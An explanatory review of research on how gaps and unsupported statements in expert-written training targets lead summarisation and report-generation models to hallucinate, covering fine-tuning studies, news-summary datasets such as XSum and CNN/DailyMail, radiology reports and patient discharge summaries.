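In the count of 303 cost-effectiveness abstracts, 29 percent omitted what the researchers had compared the treatment with. That figure doesn't show whether the omissions followed a pattern. If they didn't, a model that always took the more probable option would name the comparison every time, so its abstracts would be more complete than the authors'. If authors mostly left the comparison out when it was a weak one, such as no treatment at all, the model could learn to leave it out in exactly those abstracts.

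Word-by-word decoding can also favour an omission that most experts avoid. In the earlier headnote "Landlords are liable for defects", if 60 percent of editors add the court's condition, 15 percent might begin it with each of "unless", "if", "provided" and "except". The most probable continuation after "defects" is then a full stop, at 40 percent, so greedy decoding ends the sentence there and omits the condition. The opposite happened with the Manchester summaries because the sentences that gave a sum began with the same words.

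### Facts that the model never learned

An expert may also know things that a model could have learned from its earlier training but didn't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this problem in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). If a fine-tuning example gives "sci-fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, the model already has the fact and learns only to give correct answers. Schulman argued that if another example gives "Solo" as the title of the film about Han Solo, and that film was missing from the pretraining text, the model learns to make things up, even though the answer is correct.

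People who write training answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts a given model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model generates the answers for a smaller one. He also thought training on wrong answers could teach a model to withhold information.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a controlled experiment. They used a Google model, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened for 36 percent of the questions. They then fine-tuned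 the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but its overall accuracy on the test questions had fallen. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent overall, and from 95.6 to 55.8 percent on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. On that second group of questions, a model fine-tuned only on facts it already reliably knew went from 98.7 to 98.4 percent.

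A straight line fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / size of set) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / size of set)

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, how many known and unknown facts the model had learned to reproduce in training accounted for 86 percent of the variation in its accuracy. Each unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than each known fact raised it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. They took this as support for Schulman's view that the model learns to answer without grounds.

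Schulman had predicted that a model would invent answers it never knew, but Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured a model losing answers it used to have. These problems could have different causes, which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) set out to separate in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the main experiment, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

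Kaplan and colleagues then trained the model on invented facts about places that don't exist. Some of the places had names like those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning facts about the city-like names made the model forget facts about real cities, and it forgot more as it learned more of them, while the codes did almost no harm even with a million new facts. This counts against the idea that the model was simply picking up a habit of answering, since both kinds of place were new to it and should then have done the same damage. It also counts against the idea that new facts push out old ones for lack of room. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference, in which changing what the model stores about one name disturbs what it stores about similar names. When they penalised the model for drifting from an earlier copy of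 itself, it learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points.

That is strong evidence about forgetting, and it weakens the 2024 result as support for Schulman's claim. It doesn't refute the claim itself, since Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. Better support comes from Kang and colleagues, cited in the 2024 paper, who found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its training set. If experts answered those questions with confident statements of fact, the model produces something that looks like one.

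How the unknown facts are distributed in the training data matters too. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. When they replaced every fact of one type with unknown ones, accuracy on that type fell by more than half. When they replaced only some of the facts, accuracy declined slowly at first if the remaining known facts stayed in the training set. If they removed those known facts, leaving only unknown facts of that type, accuracy declined steeply even when the unknown facts were few. A small set of specialist summaries, each containing a kind of detail new to the model, could be harmful for the same reason, though nobody in these studies tested this.

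All three experiments relied mainly on short questions with no source to read, whereas a summarising model has the article in front of it. Kaplan and colleagues also found a smaller loss, 7.4 points, after training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. In expert-written summaries, the most likely parallel is a detail that the source lacks, such as a survival rate from a deleted table. To produce such a detail, the model has to rely on its memory or invent something.

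### Errors from perfect data

Even error-free targets would not entirely stop a model from inventing facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model pretrained on only true text still makes false statements, for reasons that stem from the loss function described at the start of this section.

They compare writing with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. The test for this task consists half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, and it uses the model's own probabilities to sort them. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Without a prompt, the result is

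err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the share of the model's output that is false. On the right, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of test statements that the model wrongly sorts as valid or invalid, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements. The last term, δ, is miscalibration, the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training data put on statements above the threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can sort the dates little better than chance, so err_iiv is near one half and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

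A calibrated model could avoid errors by declining to answer, if its training text declined often enough. Kalai and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, which depends on how many facts occur exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower, by an amount that shrinks as the data grows. With 100 million training examples, it is about 18 percent for a perfectly calibrated model.

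Kalai and colleagues assume that δ is small, and they show that it should be, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss. Maximum-likelihood training thus leads to calibration, and calibration leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern. A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. One that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent anything, so the result makes hallucination inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation, based on incentives, for why hallucination persists after further training. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to do well on such tests are rewarding guesses.

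This work is limited as evidence about summaries. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, co-author Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical". The bound on rare facts applies to arbitrary ones like birthdays, whereas most of what belongs in a summary can be read in the source. Kalai and colleagues also leave hidden context out of their definition of an error and suggest it as an extension. They note that models repeat errors in their training data, and consider this too obvious to need a proof. Their bounds are minimums, and bad targets can only be expected to add more errors.

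### Which label errors a model inherits

In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (August 2026), Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik traced errors from labels into a model that finds the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person or place. In their main experiments, a large language model rather than an expert labelled the training texts. They fine-tuned a smaller model on those labels and tested it on texts with clean labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four collections.

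| Collection | Smaller model, clean labels | Smaller model, labeller's labels | The labeller itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The smaller model ended up about as good as its labeller and 9 to 17 points worse than it could have been. Merdjanovska and colleagues also had the labeller annotate the test texts, which the smaller model had never trained on, and checked whether the two made errors in the same places. Omissions carried over more reliably than inventions. About 79 percent of the names that the smaller model missed were in places where the labeller had also erred, compared with 63 percent of the names it invented. The figure was 81 percent for names with partly wrong boundaries and 55 percent for names of the wrong type.

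These percentages overstate how many errors the model inherited, by an unknown amount, because some names are hard for any model. The comparison has no control, such as how often a model trained on clean labels makes errors in the same places. The F1 scores are better evidence that wrong labels cause errors, since only the labels differed. Another test on NoiseBench also gives better evidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues excluded every wrong label from the training loss and got scores close to those from clean data.

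The model also learned errors from NoiseBench's expert-made labels. These labels scored 94.3 against the clean labels, and the same model reached 90.2 when trained on them, compared with 94.8 when trained on the clean labels. Nearly three quarters of the experts' errors were names labelled with the wrong type, a mistake that can follow a consistent convention. One set of labels from crowd workers scored only 63.3, and the model trained on them reached 67.3. If the crowd's errors had been random, most of them should have cancelled out and left the model far closer to 94.8. The model may have learned some of them because it went through fewer than 5,000 training sentences ten times, which is enough to memorise individual mistakes. The rest were probably errors that a model could predict from the text.

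## What did experiments on news summaries show about faithfulness?

Researchers first counted unsupported statements on a large scale in news summaries, because news sites had already published hundreds of thousands of articles with short summaries. Most of the work used two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Most summaries from models trained on XSum contained unsupported statements, while those from models trained on CNN/DailyMail contained far fewer. The summaries used as training targets were an obvious possible cause, but it took several kinds of experiment to gather evidence for this.

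### Two collections made from web pages

The CNN/DailyMail dataset was first built to test how well models read. Both news sites add a few bullet points to their articles. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann and colleagues collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, and made about a million questions by blanking out one name at a time in the bullet points. Models had to fill in the missing name from the article. Other researchers later used the bullet points as target summaries.

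These targets stay close to the article, with only about 17 percent of their words not found in it. The important material in an article also tends to come early. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to pick the most important sentences in 100 articles, nearly 60 percent of their choices fell in the first third. Copying an article's first three sentences scores 40.2 on ROUGE-1, and the best of the 13 models they compared reached only 41.6. A model can therefore do well on this collection by copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always supported by the article.

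*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset designed so that copying from the input would fail. Each target summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, which a program can extract because the page's HTML labels it. The input is the rest of the article. About 36 percent of the words in the targets do not appear in the input, and copying the input's first sentence scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1.

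The journalist, however, wrote the opening sentence to introduce the article, not to summarize the paragraphs below it. In an example from Narayan and colleagues, the opening sentence reports that a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal and that a man and a child died. The next sentence refers only to "the incident". Journalists don't need to repeat a full name, title or date they have already given, so removing the first sentence can remove the only mention of that fact from the source. Many of XSum's unsupported statements probably result from the developers splitting each article in two, not from journalists' mistakes.

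### Leftover web text

Kryściński and colleagues used simple patterns to search the targets for a cruder problem, text unrelated to the summary. They found links to other stories, placeholder text and stray HTML code. One summary about the footballer Michael Carrick ended with an invitation to read about his team's Christmas party. In CNN/DailyMail, such flaws affected 0.47 percent of the training summaries, 5.92 percent of the tuning summaries and 4.19 percent of the test summaries. In Newsroom, a collection from 38 news outlets, the figure was about 3.2 percent in all three sets. They didn't examine XSum, and their patterns would have missed subtler errors, such as a wrong name.

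Leftover text of this kind still turns up in model output. *Averaging Bias* (2026) lists a summary in a faithfulness benchmark that contains the sentence "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news." The model may have learned this from flawed targets, but it could also have copied the line from the article.

The training data contained too little leftover text to explain most of the errors that Kryściński and colleagues found in the models' summaries. They checked 200 summaries by randomly chosen models against the articles, and 60 (30 percent) were factually inconsistent. In one article, a teacher named Brady Olson tackled a student who had opened fire at a school. The model's summary said that Olson had opened fire. Kryściński and colleagues didn't check the human-written summaries in the same way, so we can't tell from their count whether the models learned to make such errors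 from their training targets.

### Journalists and models under the same test

Maynez and colleagues took 500 random articles from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and highlighted any words that the article did not support. They labelled each highlighted passage as a misstatement (intrinsic) or an addition (extrinsic). A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had highlighted at least one of the same words. The annotators agreed fairly well on individual words, with kappa between 0.67 and 0.73.

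| Writer of the summary | Any unsupported statement | Additions (extrinsic) | Misstatements (intrinsic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalist | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Pointer-generator, which can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| Transformer pretrained on general text | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |

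(Some summaries contained both kinds of error, so the last two columns add up to more than the first.)

The overall rates depend heavily on the counting rule. At least one annotator evidently marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 model summaries, or 93 percent, while all three agreed on about 77 percent. The comparison between journalists and models is more reliable because the same rule applied to both. An automatic check of XSum's training data also gave a figure close to the journalists' result. *CaPE* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) removed training pairs whose summaries contained names missing from the article, which left 24.6 percent of the pairs. Maynez and colleagues had found 23.1 percent of the journalists' sentences faithful.

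The models made unsupported statements about as often as the journalists did, as one would expect if models learn the habits of the summaries they are trained on. But all four models added material somewhat less often than the journalists and misstated the article more than twice as often. A model that copied the journalists perfectly would have misstated the article in 7.4 percent of its summaries, while the four models did so in 16.9 to 19.9 percent. The pointer-generator had the fewest additions and the most misstatements, so its ability to copy the article's words did not stop it from combining them wrongly.

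Even the 7.4 percent may include few real mistakes by journalists. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" is correct, even though the article doesn't make that connection.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the models' unfaithful summaries were true. All three annotators judged 7.8 percent of the pretrained transformer's summaries to be unfaithful but true, or about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries. For the other three models, the share was between 3 and 7 percent. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them. If that is right, the journalists knew the facts they added, while the models' additions were guesses, as in Gao's account of hidden context.

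### Why models trained on CNN/DailyMail did better

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, compared the two collections directly. They gathered summaries of 250 articles from each, written by five published models for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, and had three crowd workers judge every sentence against the article. They found errors in 43 percent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92 percent of the XSum ones, even though the CNN/DailyMail summaries were about three times as long and so had more room for mistakes. (The four XSum models were the same ones that Maynez and colleagues had tested. The rate was higher this time probably because two annotators out of three were enough to count an error.)

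The overall percentages are hard to compare because most of the models differed between the two collections. The pointer-generator, which was tested on both, made errors in 26 percent of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and over 96 percent of its XSum ones. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, found a similar gap with BART, a stronger model. They used a program to find names and quantities in BART's summaries that were missing from the article. It found at least one in 3.9 percent of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 52.5 percent of the XSum ones. The program can't tell an invented name from one that a reader could infer from the article. In a manual check on CNN/DailyMail, annotators judged that 71 percent of the missing names could not be inferred.

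The kinds of error also differed between XSum and CNN/DailyMail. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) read 100 of BART's XSum summaries and classed 60 percent of the errors as additions. They also read 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten models. Only 14 percent of these contained an error, and most of the errors were misstatements. Goyal and Durrett attribute the XSum result partly to "noisy or non-factual" targets, and cite Maynez and colleagues for the figure that 75 percent of targets have this problem. But Maynez and colleagues had shown only that the articles didn't support those targets, and they assumed the targets were true.

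The two collections differ in many other ways, so these numbers don't prove that XSum's unsupported targets caused the errors. An XSum model has to compress a whole article into one sentence, mostly in new words, and its input lacks the most informative sentence. A CNN/DailyMail model can copy whole sentences, as the pointer-generator often did. Models would probably make more mistakes on XSum even if every target were fully supported, because the task is harder.

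Training the same model on a cleaned and an uncleaned version of one collection avoids this problem. The articles and the style of the summaries stay the same, so any difference in errors must come from the cleaning, as long as both versions are the same size and the cleaning hasn't also removed the harder articles. Goyal and Durrett came close to this by using an automatic detector to find unsupported words in XSum's targets and changing the training objective to take account of them. The resulting models were more factual. In medicine, Paraskevopoulou and colleagues got a more faithful model by choosing better-supported abstracts for training. These two results are better evidence that unsupported targets cause unsupported output than the far larger gap between 43 and 92 percent.

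### Additions that happen to be true

Some of the additions are useful. One BART summary refers to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article has only "Mr Juncker". The added first name and title are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't know who he is.

In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) checked all 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles, first against the article and then against the web. The articles supported 67.7 percent of them. Another 15.5 percent were unsupported but true, 14.8 percent were unsupported and not true, and 1.9 percent misused something from the article. They counted anything they could neither confirm nor refute online as not true, so a few of those may have been correct.

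Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated details are factual. This holds if only additions count as hallucinations, since 51 percent of them were true. If the misused details count too, the share drops to 48 percent.

Either figure looks far better than the one in nine that Maynez and colleagues found for their best model. BART may have learned more facts, but the two studies also measured different things. Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately, whereas Maynez and colleagues required everything in a summary to be true and all three annotators to agree. If a summary has two additions and each has an independent 51 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 26 percent.

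Unsupported targets teach models to add background. Cao and colleagues' result could be used to argue that this does little harm, which is fair for the true additions, since readers want them, but the same training also produces false ones. In a summary about the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, BART placed the event at "the Waverley cafe", when it had happened at the Lindt Cafe. Nothing in the wording distinguishes this error from the correct addition of Juncker's title. Each addition has roughly even odds of being true, so a reader who has only the summary would have to look all of them up to find out which to believe.

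The model's probabilities carry some information about which additions are false. Cao and colleagues found that false additions tended to have low probability, both with and without the article as input. A classifier that used these probabilities, along with whether the detail appeared in the article, correctly judged whether a detail was true in 91 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent when checking only whether it appeared in the article. Developers can use these probabilities to remove doubtful additions, but readers never see them.

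True details that a model adds from memory can also become outdated. Juncker stopped being president of the European Commission in 2019, but a model that adds titles this way will keep giving him that one until someone retrains it. This is a particular problem in news, which mostly reports recent changes.

### Prompted models

By 2022, developers could get a summary without training a model on the CNN/DailyMail or XSum collections. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They asked it to summarise an article in a given number of sentences. They compared it with BRIO, then among the best models fine-tuned on either collection, and T0, which had been trained on many tasks at once, including summarising articles from both collections.

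To make sure that no model had seen the articles before, they used 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published between March and June 2022. Three people compared the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, without any definition of quality. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58 percent of the CNN articles and 57 percent of the BBC ones. BRIO's was the best for 36 and 20 percent. (ROUGE, computed on older articles with human-written references, ranked GPT-3 last on both collections.)

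BRIO's results also differed between the two sources. Readers rated the summary by the version trained on CNN/DailyMail worst for 24 percent of the CNN articles, and the summary by the version trained on XSum worst for 56 percent of the BBC articles. They often said the XSum version's summary was misleading or incorrect. T0, which was also trained on XSum, was rated worst for only 29 percent of the BBC articles. Goyal and colleagues suggest that T0's training on other tasks diluted the effect of XSum's targets, but they didn't test this.

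BRIO's XSum version was at a disadvantage because it had learned from articles without their first sentence but was tested on complete ones. For about 30 percent of the BBC articles, its output was obviously unusable. One summary consisted of a caption reading "All images" followed by the name of a school campus. Goyal and colleagues replaced such outputs with better candidates from the same model where they could. Otherwise, they removed the article's first sentence and tried again, which often led to factual errors. This is a realistic test for someone who wants to use the model, but it mixes the effect of unsupported targets with that of an unfamiliar input.

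GPT-3 differed from BRIO in much more than its training targets. It had 175 billion parameters, far more than BRIO, and its instruction training included summaries of some kind, though apparently not from these two collections. It also stayed closer to the source on the BBC articles, where new words made up 16 percent of its summaries, compared with 25 percent of BRIO's. The experiment shows that a good news summariser didn't need XSum's targets, but not how much of the improvement came from avoiding them.

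Goyal and colleagues say they rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries, but this is an impression from reading them, and they don't give an error rate. They also expected that a model fine-tuned on a large set of carefully written summaries might still beat GPT-3. They objected to training targets scraped from web pages simply because they were available.

### Errors in newer models

The XSum counts describe models from 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what models do in 2026. Researchers still rely on them. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) calls factual inconsistency a central limitation of this kind of summarising, and its review of the evidence includes studies by Maynez and colleagues and by Pagnoni and colleagues. Neither study shows how often current models make unsupported statements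 about the news, which remains uncertain.

More recently, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, for faithful, concise summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They used greedy decoding. Two experienced annotators checked each summary for each type of error. Of 192 summaries, 70.3 percent contained at least one hallucination.

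That is close to the rates on XSum, but the two figures measure different things. These summaries ran to as many as nine sentences, and a single hallucination anywhere was enough for a summary to be counted. Ramnath and colleagues also defined hallucination broadly, to include reporting two remarks in the wrong order or guessing why someone asked a question. Most individual types of hallucination appeared in roughly 15 to 30 percent of summaries.

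The closest evidence for models from 2026 is Singha Roy and colleagues' finding that research agents often make stronger claims than the documents they cite support. Those agents wrote long reports from many sources, so we can't infer an error rate for news summaries from this result.

Unsupported targets cannot fully explain the errors that remain. Some of Llama's summaries credited a remark to the wrong speaker or attached a description to the wrong thing, although the correct version was in the conversation. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail made similar mistakes despite its more reliable targets. Goyal and Durrett quote a summary that said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The model had merged two facts while shortening the text. Maynez and colleagues' table also shows that models misstated the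 source more often than the journalists did.

Targets may still contribute to such mistakes through their style. According to Goyal and Durrett, models trained on XSum learn to combine information from distant parts of an article, and this accounts for much of the 40 percent of BART's errors that were not additions. Models would still learn to do this if the targets contained no unsupported words, and they could still get facts wrong in the process.

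## How do medical reports and discharge notes pass on their gaps?

Radiology offers a clearer test than news of whether unsupported targets cause unsupported output. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually has the patient's earlier scans as well, so they write that a shadow is "unchanged" or that the fluid has "decreased". Many models have been trained to write such reports from a single new image, and they also write "unchanged", even though they never received the earlier scans. One image can't show whether anything has changed, so the models must have learned the word from their training reports. Researchers can also find most of these errors by searching for a few words, without asking a doctor to check each report.

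### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

For *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, for 18 words that radiologists use in comparisons, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". They found at least one in 76.3 percent of the reports. The share that make a comparison is somewhat lower, because the most common of the 18 words, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine". The paper's sample reports from three published models all contain a comparison. From a single image, one model generated a report that the outlines of the heart and the middle of the chest "are stable".

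Quigley, Cha and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model called RadTex on about 369,000 X-ray images with their reports. Using a word search, they found references to earlier examinations in 43.0 percent of the reports it generated. They then deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" (as in "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the model from scratch. The references fell by 99.8 percent. Because only the target reports had changed, this is very strong evidence that the model had learned this error from expert-written text.

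The 99.8 percent figure applies only to the wording that Quigley and colleagues deleted, because they searched the output with the same tool they had used to clean the training reports. Other comparisons remained, such as the chest contours that "are stable in appearance" and the "residual" pleural effusion in a sample report from the final model. Ramesh and colleagues found "stable" in 19 percent of MIMIC-CXR reports, and the filter left it in place unless the sentence also contained one of the two deleted terms. The model seems to have lost only the phrases that were removed from its targets.

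The cleaning also lowered RadTex's clinical score by 4.0 percent. This score compares the medical findings in each generated report with those in the radiologist's report. One likely reason is that the deleted sentences contained findings as well as comparisons. In a MIMIC-CXR report that Ramesh and colleagues reproduce, one sentence both compares the image with an earlier one and reports pneumonia, so deleting it removes the diagnosis from the target. In a separate test, though, the part of RadTex that analyses images became slightly better at recognising nine conditions after the cleaning.

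Editing a sentence can remove the comparison and keep the finding. Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two automatic methods. In the first, a classifier picked out sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the second, a small model marked each word to keep or delete. On reports held back for testing, the second method came much closer to the human edits, with an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.56 for the first, and it was cheaper to run. They applied it to the whole collection, which cut the number of comparison words from 259,376 to 82,074 but left some fragments without a verb, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

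They then retrained a model that chooses suitable reports or sentences from a bank of existing ones. Its scores rose slightly on all three measures. In one setting, for example, its overlap in clinical facts with the radiologist's report rose from 0.1045 to 0.1056. But annotators had also removed the comparisons from the test references, so a model trained on similarly cleaned text would match them better anyway. Ramesh and colleagues don't report how many comparisons remained in the model's output. Their experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the one with RadTex.

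Some comparisons with earlier images can't be rewritten from the text alone. A reader can't tell from "heart size is stable" whether the heart is normal or enlarged. In *VividMed*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite reports to include only what a single image could show. If a report described a slight improvement in pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) since the day before, the language model was told to write only that there was edema. If a report described the heart's outline as stable, the language model was told to delete the remark, which replaces an unsupported statement with an omission. They didn't test separately how this rewriting affected the model they trained.

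### Supplying the earlier scans, or steering the model

Luo and colleagues would have preferred to give the model everything the radiologist had, but they considered this infeasible because most public collections don't contain it all. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) supplied as much of it as they could in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*. They fine-tuned two copies of MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, on target reports that kept their comparisons with earlier studies. One copy learned to write reports from a single image. The other also received additional views of the chest, the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and up to two earlier studies, where these existed.

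Kang and colleagues then tested both copies without the extra material, so neither had any basis for a comparison. They searched the output for 33 terms such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". In the Findings section, which describes the image in detail, 22.9 percent of the first copy's reports contained at least one of these terms, compared with 10.7 percent of the second copy's. In the Impression section, the shares were 43.8 and 25.8 percent. The second copy was trained on reports with comparisons alongside the scans that justified them, so it could learn to make comparisons only when it had something to compare with.

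The second copy still made many unfounded comparisons, probably because a patient's first study in the collection is often not the patient's first scan, and the radiologist may have looked at an earlier one that the collection lacks. Some of the 33 terms can also appear without a comparison. Because the second copy received several kinds of extra material, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the earlier scans.

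The extra material improved accuracy mainly when the model also had it while writing the report. On the main test set, the version trained and tested on single images had a clinical score of 52.7 for Impressions. The version trained with the extra material scored 51.6 when tested without it and 57.1 when tested with it. A hospital that can't give its model earlier scans would therefore get fewer false comparisons from this kind of training, but not better diagnoses.

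In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to cleaning the targets because a model trained without any valid comparisons can't make one later, even if a doctor gives it the earlier scan. They also point out that developers have to repeat the retraining for every new model. Instead, they change the model's behaviour while it writes.

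Their method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an image and text. Li and colleagues gave the model pairs of reports on the same image, one with comparisons and one without, and recorded how the activations differed. They grouped the differences by type of comparison, such as "improved", "worsened" or "unchanged", and found the main direction of difference in each group. Averaging these directions was meant to cancel out the medical content, which varies between groups, and leave only what the comparisons have in common. They then shifted the activations in the opposite direction while the model wrote its reports. A user can turn this off when an earlier scan is available.

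On MIMIC-CXR, steering reduced sentences with false comparisons from 0.22 to 0.16 per report for BiomedGPT, and the model's clinical score rose from 0.22 to 0.32. The share of comparison words barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.79 percent. On the same dataset, a second model became slightly more likely to refer to earlier scans, according to a classifier. A third model, which had rarely made comparisons before steering, didn't change. So far, steering has removed far fewer false comparisons than cleaning the targets, and it has worked reliably on only one of the three models.

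The objection about lost ability applies to models that will receive earlier scans. A model that only ever gets one image loses nothing when its developers remove comparisons from its targets. Turning off the steering wouldn't help such a model much either, because it has learned the words for comparison but not how to compare two images. For a model that will have access to a patient's history, training on the earlier scans is the better solution, because only that one of the three teaches the model when a comparison is justified.

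### Patient summaries with the additions removed

Hospital discharge papers also include instructions for the patient, which explain in plain language what happened and what to do next. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used these instructions from a Boston hospital as targets and the Brief Hospital Course, a paragraph written for other doctors, as the source. The doctor who wrote the instructions had the whole record and may have known of a change made just before the patient left, but the model gets only the Brief Hospital Course.

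Two sixth-year medical students compared 100 of the doctors' summaries with this source and marked 286 unsupported statements. Of these, 271 added information that wasn't in the source and 15 contradicted it. The largest groups were single words (76), medical conditions (52) and times (35). Working separately, the students agreed on average on about 1.55 of the 2.86 statements per summary, and they settled the rest by discussion. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that such additions are common in practice and usually shouldn't count as errors by the doctor.

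They then removed or replaced all the marked statements by hand. They trained one copy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 without training it, giving it five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples in its prompt. Each version summarised the same 20 new cases, and the two annotators checked the results in shuffled order. The table gives averages per summary.

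| Model and examples | Unsupported statements | Missing key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, trained on 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, five original summaries in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned summaries in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

After training on the original summaries, Llama 2 made unsupported statements nearly as often as the doctors. In one example, it told an invented patient to increase a diabetes drug to a specific dose that wasn't in the source. Training on the cleaned summaries reduced the number of unsupported statements over 20 cases from 52 to 31. Additions fell from 49 to 27, while contradictions went from three to four. This is consistent with the model having learned from its training summaries to add unsupported details, but misreading the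 source for other reasons.

However, if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, Llama 2's results varied so much from case to case that the difference of 1.05 is only about one and a half standard errors, which chance alone could produce. The result is more believable because it agrees with the X-ray experiments, where the effect was much larger.

GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so the cleaned examples helped it little. The original examples may have made it worse, though that difference too is within the range of chance. The Llama 2 model trained on cleaned summaries still left out nearly four key facts per case, because cleaning had not added missing facts to those summaries.

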